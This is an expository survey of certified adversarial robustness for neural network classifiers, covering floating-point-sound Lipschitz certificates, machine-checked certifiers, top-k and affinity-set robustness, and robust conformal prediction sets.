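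Murray calculates the error terms layer by layer. The input is exact, so the error starts at zero. Each layer can multiply the incoming error by roughly its spectral norm, and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. Adding 1,000,000 to the neurons of the MNIST network therefore defeats the old certificate but not the new one. The change leaves K the same but makes the error terms enormous, so the new test certifies none of the altered networks' images at the usual radii.

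The theorem applies only to networks with fully connected layers and activation functions that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU but not sigmoid. The weights, biases and inputs must be numbers that the format can represent, and the hardware must round the result of each operation to the nearest such number. No result may exceed the largest number in the format (overflow), and the certifier checks this for the whole ball. The theorem does not cover hardware that merges several operations into one.

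The price is a lower share of certified inputs. Murray measured it for six float32 networks:

| Data | ε | Real arithmetic | Floating point, worst-case errors | Floating point, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
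| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The last column uses extra information available before deployment. The certifier runs the same network in double precision and measures how much the float32 values differ at the centre of the ball. It also replaces the worst-case sizes of the intermediate numbers with measured sizes plus an allowance for the rest of the ball. This recovers about half of the 27-point loss on CIFAR-10 and most of the loss on HIGGS.

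Murray attributes the result for CIFAR-10 to inputs that are large compared with the certified radius ε. The vector length of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for the characters, so the bound on rounding error is large relative to the change that the certificate must cover. Network size doesn't explain the result, because the network for 62 characters has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 points. Much of the CIFAR-10 loss probably comes from loose bounds rather than certificates that were actually false, since the search had found no false certificate for the unaltered network at this radius.

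Precision matters much more than these differences between datasets. The new test certifies exactly the same inputs as the real-number test in double precision, but none in 16-bit floating point. At 16 bits, nu for a layer with 3,072 inputs is 3,072 × 2⁻¹¹ = 1.5, so the error bound is larger than the sum of the absolute values.

Other methods that account for floating-point execution can verify fewer inputs. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, which he believes is the only other public verifier that does this for networks of this size. On four of five image networks, ERAN's float32 mode verified at most 0.02% of the images as both robust and correctly labelled, even though it covered a smaller set of perturbations.

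### What a machine has checked, and what it has not

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, and a program verifier can do the same for a claim about code. Errors in the older certifier show why checking the code is worthwhile. It mishandled ties, and it also added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length to avoid dividing by zero, which made the Lipschitz constants too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues altered an MNIST network to exploit this second flaw and found adversarial inputs at ε = 1.58 for 8,682 test images that the certifier had approved.

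They wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The main procedure takes a vector of logits v′, a radius ε and a table of Lipschitz constants. If it returns "true", then for every network and input that produce exactly v′, and for which the constants are valid, no input within ε of that input has a different argmax. A second verified procedure computes the constants. It approaches each layer's spectral norm from above, so stopping early can only make the certificate more conservative. Dafny treats all the numbers as reals and runs the program with fractions of unlimited precision. On MNIST, the verified code certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code.

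The theorem assumes exact logits, but a deployed network supplies rounded ones, so the premise is usually false, though often only by a tiny amount. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The proof also takes some standard facts about norms as axioms, and the specification covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Computing the constants in exact arithmetic took 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray does the main multiplications in double precision and adds a proven allowance for their rounding, which takes 19.5 seconds.

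George and colleagues let a user interpret the same network in several number systems. They prove that if each input lies in its interval, every later value lies in the interval their procedure computes for it. For a classifier, the checker applies the margin test to these intervals. The general theorem assumes a stated model of arithmetic, which may be the real numbers or a model that rounds after each operation. They also wrote a bit-by-bit model of float32 in Lean and proved that its basic operations agree with the rounding model as long as nothing overflows or becomes undefined.

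George and colleagues can't use Lean to reason about the processor's own floating-point operations, so they explicitly assume that these agree with the bit-by-bit model. They make the same assumption about code that runs on graphics processors. Running everything in the model would avoid the assumption but is very slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage took about 1,212 seconds in the model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python code.

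*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) instead checks the output of Marabou, an exact solver. When Marabou reports that a query has no counterexample, it can supply a certificate in the form of a tree. The branches split the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off, and each leaf contains multipliers that show that its linear constraints contradict each other.

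A query about the boundary of a top-2 set shows how the multipliers work. Take the earlier network where B's logit is 4.75 + 0.75t and C's is 3.25 + 1.25t, for t between −1 and 1. A counterexample needs C's lead s over B to be zero or more, and s must satisfy

0.5t − 1.5 − s = 0.

But with t at most 1 and s at least 0, the left side is at most −1, so no counterexample exists. This proof needs only one equation, with a multiplier of 1. When there are many equations, the checker multiplies each by its given multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the total can't be zero within the bounds. This takes only arithmetic, even though finding the multipliers may take a long search.

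Desmartin and colleagues wrote their checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the checker that runs is the one they proved sound. Their theorem states that if the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution. The checker uses exact arithmetic, and on average it took between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking together. The theorem is about the constraints, so a user must still trust that they describe the deployed network and the intended claim.

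Of the four theorems, only Murray's directly establishes that a floating-point network keeps its label. He proved it in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that runs is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which he tested and audited but did not verify. Tobler and colleagues have a verified program, but their theorem is about real arithmetic.

| Work | What the machine-checked theorem covers | Numbers | What remains trusted |
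|---|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues (Dafny) | The argmax stays the same within ε | Exact | Axioms about norms; that the logits supplied are exact |
| George and colleagues (Lean) | The intervals contain the network's values | Exact or rounded, as stated | That hardware and outside code follow the stated model |
| Desmartin and colleagues (Imandra) | The constraints have no solution | Exact | That the constraints describe the network and the claim |
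| Murray (Rocq) | The floating-point argmax stays the same within ε | Rounded | Axioms about norms; the Python program; that hardware follows the model |

In every row, the user must also trust the proof tool and the wording of the theorem. Murray used generative AI to help write the Rocq proofs and audited the definitions, axioms and main statements himself. Those are the right parts to audit because Rocq rejects an invalid proof, whoever wrote it, but can't check whether a valid theorem expresses the intended claim.

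### What a theorem about sets would need

None of the four papers lists a theorem about top-k sets among its main results. The theorems by Murray and by Tobler and colleagues are about the argmax, and George and colleagues' margin test compares one label with all the others. For a classifier with four labels, Desmartin and colleagues' checker could confirm each of the four comparisons needed to show that the top-2 set is fixed, but a separate proof would be needed that these comparisons together imply a fixed set.

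The missing theorem is short. Let S be a set of k labels. Suppose that Lᵢ and Uᵢ are lower and upper bounds on the real logit of each label i throughout the ball, and that every computed logit is within η of its real value. If

Lᵢ − Uⱼ > 2η for every label i in S and every label j outside S,

then S is the program's top-k set at every input in the ball that the program can receive.

This holds because, for any such input, the computed logit of i exceeds that of j by at least Lᵢ − Uⱼ − 2η, which is positive. Every label in S therefore scores strictly higher than every label outside it, and since S has k members, it is the top-k set.

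Most of the work in a proof assistant would go into the definitions. The definition of the top-k set has to cover tied logits, and the last step of the proof needs a counting lemma. A theorem about relaxed top-K robustness must also use the same k for every input in the ball.

The existing proofs contain much of what a Lipschitz version needs. Tobler and colleagues prove their Lipschitz bound for any pair of different labels, so the new procedure would compare each label in the top-k set with each label outside it, instead of one winner with every other label. Murray's three inequalities don't require the first label to be the winner either. Passing his test on all k(m − k) such pairs, where m is the number of labels, would therefore certify a fixed top-k set for the floating-point program.

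Because the inequality is strict, a routine that returns k labels would never have to break a tie between a label in S and one outside it. Labels inside S might still tie, and the index rule would then affect only the order in which the program lists them.

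## What is a certified set of labels good for?

If a program certifies the set {highway, annual crop} for a satellite image, the user learns that the network gives every image in the ball one of these two labels, but not which one. Whether this helps depends on what the image shows and what the user has to decide.

### Images with more than one reasonable label

Leino and Fredrikson chose the EuroSAT satellite images because the labels overlap. Each image has one of ten labels, which include "highway", "river", "annual crop" and "residential buildings", but an image of a road through a field fits two. The relaxed network certified 72% of the highway images that the standard network rejected. These were about 28% of all highway images. Many of the certified sets match what the images show. The set often contains "highway" and "annual crop" for a road through a field, and "highway" and "residential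 buildings" for a road near houses.

Leino and Fredrikson report a similar trend for rivers but give no rate. The certified sets for river images often include "highway", because at 64 × 64 pixels a river and a road can look almost the same. Only one of those labels is true of such an image, and an attacker may be able to make the network return the wrong one. If an image shows both a road and a field, however, both labels are true, so an attacker who switches between them doesn't make the answer false.

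### What the user has to decide

Suppose a mapping agency uses the network to find new roads. An attacker who wants to keep a road off the map only has to change the winner from "highway" to "annual crop", and the certificate for {highway, annual crop} doesn't rule this out. To rule it out, the agency needs a certificate that "highway" is the unique winner.

Now suppose the agency wants to know how much forest is left, and counts each image as forest or not forest. Both labels count as "not forest", so the attacker's choice between them doesn't affect the count. The same holds for any decision in which each label leads to one action. If all the labels in a candidate set S lead to the same action, that action is the same throughout the ball, because the winner always belongs to S. A tie for first place doesn't change the action either, since all the tied labels are in S.

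A large set can therefore be more useful than a small one. For the forest count, a candidate set of all nine labels other than "forest" settles whether to count the input, while {forest, pasture} does not. Certifying the nine-label set only requires proving that "forest" never wins or ties for first place. A relaxed top-3 certificate can't return a set of nine labels, but a verifier that excludes labels one at a time can. However, a set of nine labels out of ten provides very little information if nobody knows in advance how it will be used.

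Some systems have to act on a single label. Suppose a machine sorts letters by a handwritten digit, and the certified set is {4, 9}. Sending a letter to the wrong depot costs €5, and having a clerk read it costs €0.20. If the two digits lead to different depots, either choice could cost €5, so the machine should pass the letter to the clerk. It would do the same without a certificate, so the set saves nothing. If both digits lead to the same depot, the machine can send the letter there and save the €0.20.

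In the first case, the clerk at least knows which two digits to compare. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Cresswell and colleagues in which sets of labels made people's decisions faster and more accurate. But those sets came from conformal prediction, a method designed to include the true label at a chosen rate, so the result may not apply to candidate sets.

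An attacker can also affect which set the user sees, because someone may already have changed the input that a deployed program receives. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the usual procedure is to certify a ball around the received input. If the original input is within ε of the received one, it lies in this ball, so a certified candidate set includes the label the network would have given the original.

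The attack may still enlarge the set. Let the logits of A, B and C be −x, x and −3, with ε = 0.5. At x = 0.8, the ball runs from 0.3 to 1.3 and B wins everywhere in it, so the program can certify {B}. If an attacker moves x to 0.4, the ball runs from −0.1 to 0.9 and A wins in part of it, so the smallest candidate set is {A, B}. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that searches for the perturbation that makes a conformal set as large as possible. In the letter example, such an attack could send more letters to the clerk, but it couldn't make the machine act on a label outside the set.

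### Groupings approved in advance

The attacker's freedom to choose within a set is harmless only if the labels in it are interchangeable for the user's purpose. Leino and Fredrikson therefore let the user list in advance which labels may appear together. They call each approved group an affinity set. A network is affinity robust at x if, for every x′ in the ball, there are a k and an approved group S such that

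Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x′) and Fᵏ(x) ⊆ S.

As with relaxed top-K robustness, the definition lets k depend on x′, but the certificate uses one k for the whole ball. It computes the same margins mᵏ(x) and ignores every k whose top-k set doesn't fit inside an approved group. In the earlier example with logits 5, 4.6, 3 and 1, the margins were −0.6 for {A}, 0.6 for {A, B} and 1 for {A, B, C}. If {A, B} is an approved group, the certificate accepts the input. If the only approved groups are {A, C} and {B, D}, the certificate can use only {A}, whose margin is negative, so it rejects the input.

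If every label belongs to at least one group, a set of one label always fits within a group, so a unique winner satisfies affinity robustness. Affinity robustness is then weaker than a unique-winner claim but stronger than relaxed top-K robustness, where K is the size of the largest group.

Approved groups can overlap. For EuroSAT, Leino and Fredrikson first allowed each label to appear with "highway" and "river", which gives groups such as {forest, highway, river} and {pasture, highway, river}. Because a certified set must fit inside one group, an attacker can't change "forest" to "pasture" within the ball, even though both may appear with "highway". In a second version, they also allowed "annual crop" to appear with "permanent crop". For CIFAR-100, they used the dataset's 20 superclasses, each of which contains five related labels, such as five kinds of tree. The table gives their results,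 with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system in the last row:

| Data | Approved groups | ε | Verified-robust accuracy | Rejected | Accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | any label with highway and river | 0.141 | 0.798 | 0.170 | 0.917 |
| EuroSAT | as above, plus the two crop labels together | 0.141 | 0.819 | 0.151 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | the 20 superclasses | 0.141 | 0.323 | 0.599 | 0.520 |
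| ACAS Xu | pairs of neighbouring advisories | 0.010 | 0.749 | 0.195 | 0.858 |

About half of the gain in verified-robust accuracy from standard to relaxed training remains when a certificate may only combine labels from an approved list. The share was 44% for the second EuroSAT version and 53% for the CIFAR-100 superclasses.

The CIFAR-100 result is the fairer test because the superclasses came with the dataset. Leino and Fredrikson proposed the EuroSAT groups after looking at test images that the standard network had rejected. Grouping labels because a network confuses them improves the score, but doesn't show that the confusion is harmless. The EuroSAT affinity networks were also trained with a different loss from the standard and relaxed networks, which may account for some of the difference in results.

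On CIFAR-100, 78% of the relaxed network's certificates contained labels from only one superclass, even though it wasn't trained to keep them together. Discarding the other 22% would raise its rejection rate from 56.2% to about 65.8%. The network trained with superclasses rejected only 59.9%, and it certified 34% of the images for which the relaxed network had mixed superclasses. So it's better to include the approved groups in training than to filter the certificates afterwards.

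For ACAS Xu, the approved groups were the four pairs of neighbouring advisories, from "hard left" with "left" to "right" with "hard right". The original data are not public, so Leino and Fredrikson generated random inputs and labelled them with a published network. They set ε to 0.01 because the closest two inputs with different labels were about 0.02 apart. That distance depends on how densely they sampled, since inputs on either side of a border between advisories can be arbitrarily close. The network they trained rejected 19.5% of inputs. They didn't report results for a standard or relaxed network, so the experiment shows that the property is quick to certify, but not how much the approved groups helped.

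It also shows that the designer must choose the groups carefully. "Left" and "hard left" turn the aircraft the same way. "Left" and "clear of conflict" are also neighbours, but "clear of conflict" means flying straight on. If another aircraft is ahead, an attacker who can switch the output from "left" to "clear of conflict" may be able to prevent the turn. A list of groups applies to every input, so the designer must allow this pair for all inputs or for none.

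Another solution is to choose the acceptable labels separately for each image. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran nine other networks on each MNIST digit and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. They then required the winner to stay among the accepted labels throughout the ball, which is a candidate-set claim. This claim neither implies affinity robustness nor follows from it, because the top-k sets may change while the winner stays acceptable, and an approved group may include a label that fewer than three of the nine networks gave for that image.

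They used the same voting method to check counterexamples to ordinary unique-winner claims. A counterexample counted as a false alarm if the new label was acceptable for the changed image, such as a "0" altered until it also looked like a "6". Their tables list 190 false alarms among 3,320 counterexamples on MNIST (5.7%) and 75 among 2,231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4%). They quote rates of 6.9% and 1.95%, which match only the first column of each table. Checking the 695 counterexamples in the first MNIST column by hand raised the number of false alarms from 48 to 79, or 11.4%.

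Most of the counterexamples were real mistakes. For the same MNIST network and radius, replacing the unique-winner claim with the acceptable-label claim raised the number of proofs only from 294 to 307, out of 993 images. The networks had no robustness training, and most digits have only one reasonable label. Leino and Fredrikson left out MNIST and CIFAR-10 because they wanted datasets with many fine-grained or overlapping labels.

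### The network's winner and the true label

A candidate set contains every label that the network assigns to inputs in the ball, but the network may be wrong. If it labels a lake "river" everywhere in the ball, {river} is a correct certificate even though it omits the true label, "sea/lake". The set is certain to contain the true label only if the network labels at least one input in the ball correctly.

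In the affinity results for the CIFAR-100 network, 40.1% of the images were certified, but only 32.3% of all images had a certified set with the correct label. About one in five certified images therefore had no certified set that included it. The same was true of 3.5% of the certified images for the second EuroSAT version and 7% of the certified inputs for ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu labels came from the published network, so its figures measure only agreement with that network, not whether the advisory was safe.

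Candidate sets are one of several outputs that avoid committing to a single label. The others have different guarantees:

| Output | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Candidate set | Every label the network gives in the ball is in the set. |
| One label or abstention | If the program names a label, the network gives only that label in the ball. If it abstains, there is no guarantee. |
| Inflated argmax | If two vectors of scores are close enough, their sets share at least one label. |
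| Robust conformal set | The set contains the true label for at least a stated share of inputs, on average, even after a perturbation. |

### Abstention

Abstaining gives the same information as returning the full list of labels, which is always a candidate set. A smaller set is more useful than abstention only if it rules out a label that matters. In the letter example, {4, 9} helps if both digits lead to the same depot, while abstaining always sends the letter to the clerk.

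Zargarbashi and colleagues weaken the guarantee to reduce the computation that certificates require. They replace the full method, which certifies each image from 1,950 noisy copies, with a quick test that needs only one pass through the network. They tune the test on unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs both pass it and have had their label changed by a perturbation. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, 56% of the images passed the quick test, while the full method certified 70%. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so up to 5/56, or about 9%, of the inputs that pass could have a changed label.

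### Sets that overlap when the scores are close

*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2025) replaces the argmax with a rule that can return several labels. Let w be the vector of scores, which are estimated probabilities in the paper, and let τ be a positive tolerance. For each label j, let Rⱼ be the set of score vectors in which j leads every other label by at least τ/√2. The inflated argmax returns every label j for which the distance from w to Rⱼ is less than τ.

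With two labels, this rule returns the winner, and also the other label if it trails by less than τ/√2. For τ = 0.05, that limit is about 0.035, so the rule returns both labels for scores of 0.51 and 0.49 but only the first for 0.52 and 0.48. Soloff and colleagues prove that the sets for any two score vectors less than τ apart share at least one label.

Their stability theorem concerns changes to the training data, not to the input. It applies to a classifier that averages the probabilities from many networks, each trained on a random part of the data. For any fixed test input, it limits how often removing one training example gives a set that has no label in common with the original set. With 60,000 training examples, ten labels, networks trained on half the data and τ = 0.05, the limit is

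0.9/(0.05² × 59,999) ≈ 0.006,

so at most 0.6% of the possible removals can have this effect. The theorem assumes an average over every possible half of the data. Soloff and colleagues approximated this with 1,000 random halves of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and tried 500 removals. None of the 10,000 test images ever received two sets with no label in common, and the sets contained 1.018 labels on average. With the ordinary argmax, 96.6% of the removals changed the label of the least stable image.

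We can also apply the overlap result to perturbed inputs if we know how far the perturbations can move the scores. If the scores move by less than τ throughout the ball, the set at every point in the ball shares a label with the set at the centre. But the shared label may not be the winner at the perturbed point. Let τ = 0.1, and let the scores of A and B be 0.55 and 0.45, so the set is {A}. A perturbation that changes the scores to 0.49 and 0.51 moves the score vector by only 0.085. The new set, {A, B}, overlaps with the old one, but B is now the winner, so {A} was not a candidate set.

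The inflated argmax does give a candidate set if the scores move by less than (1 − 1/√2)τ, or about 0.29τ. Suppose label j wins at a score vector v within this distance of w. Raising j's score in v by τ/√2 gives a vector in Rⱼ. The distance from w to Rⱼ is therefore less than (1 − 1/√2)τ + τ/√2 = τ, so the set at w includes j.

### Sets that cover the true label

Conformal prediction starts from labelled images held out of training. It uses the network's output to score how poorly each possible label fits an image. It then sorts the scores of the true labels and picks a threshold near the highest. For a new image, it returns every label with a score at or below that threshold.

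With 19 labelled images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are ranked, so it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 18/20 = 90%. This guarantee holds for any network, although a poor one produces larger sets.

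A perturbation breaks this argument because the new image no longer comes from the same source. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal sets then fail to reach their stated coverage. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) restores the guarantee with a Lipschitz constant. If no label's score can change by more than Kε within the ball, a true label that scores at most the threshold q on the original image scores at most q + Kε on the perturbed one. Returning every label that scores at most q + Kε therefore keeps the 90% guarantee.

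Allowing for perturbations makes the sets larger. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.02 and a target of 90%, the robust sets of Massena and colleagues contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average. They included the true label for 97.4% of the test images, so the allowance was more cautious than necessary. A competing method based on noisy copies returned all 1,000 labels every time. That method used a different network and only 500 images, but when Massena and colleagues also used 500 images, their sets still averaged only 118.5 labels. A set of 111 labels rules out most of the list but is rarely enough to choose an action, unless many of its labels lead to the same one.

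Massena and colleagues also show how to keep the ordinary, smaller sets. On a separate group of labelled images, they count how often the true label provably stays in the ordinary set throughout the ball. After a correction for sampling error, this gives a lower bound on coverage under attack that holds for all radii at once with high probability. The user then knows how far coverage could fall, without enlarging the sets to guarantee a fixed rate.

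Methods that use noisy copies have become cheaper. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski need about 150 copies per image on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods needed around 10,000 to keep the sets reasonably small. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one, and report sets of similar size to those from about 100 copies. They aim for a higher coverage rate than the user asked for, so that the rate is still high enough after an attack. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, a target of 90% means calibrating for

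Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.25/0.5) ≈ 96.3%.

This guarantee holds on average over both the images and the random noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed. The network intrusion detection method in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) scores a representation of the data that the permitted attacks leave unchanged, so it doesn't need to bound the change in the score.

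Conformal coverage is a rate across images, so it doesn't guarantee that the set for any particular image contains the correct label. With ten equally common labels, a method could reach 90% coverage by always covering nine of them and never covering "river". A candidate set's guarantee holds for every certified image but concerns only the network's own answers. A conformal set can leave out the network's winner, or be empty if every label fits poorly. A user who needs both guarantees can take the union of the two sets, because adding labels never invalidates either guarantee.
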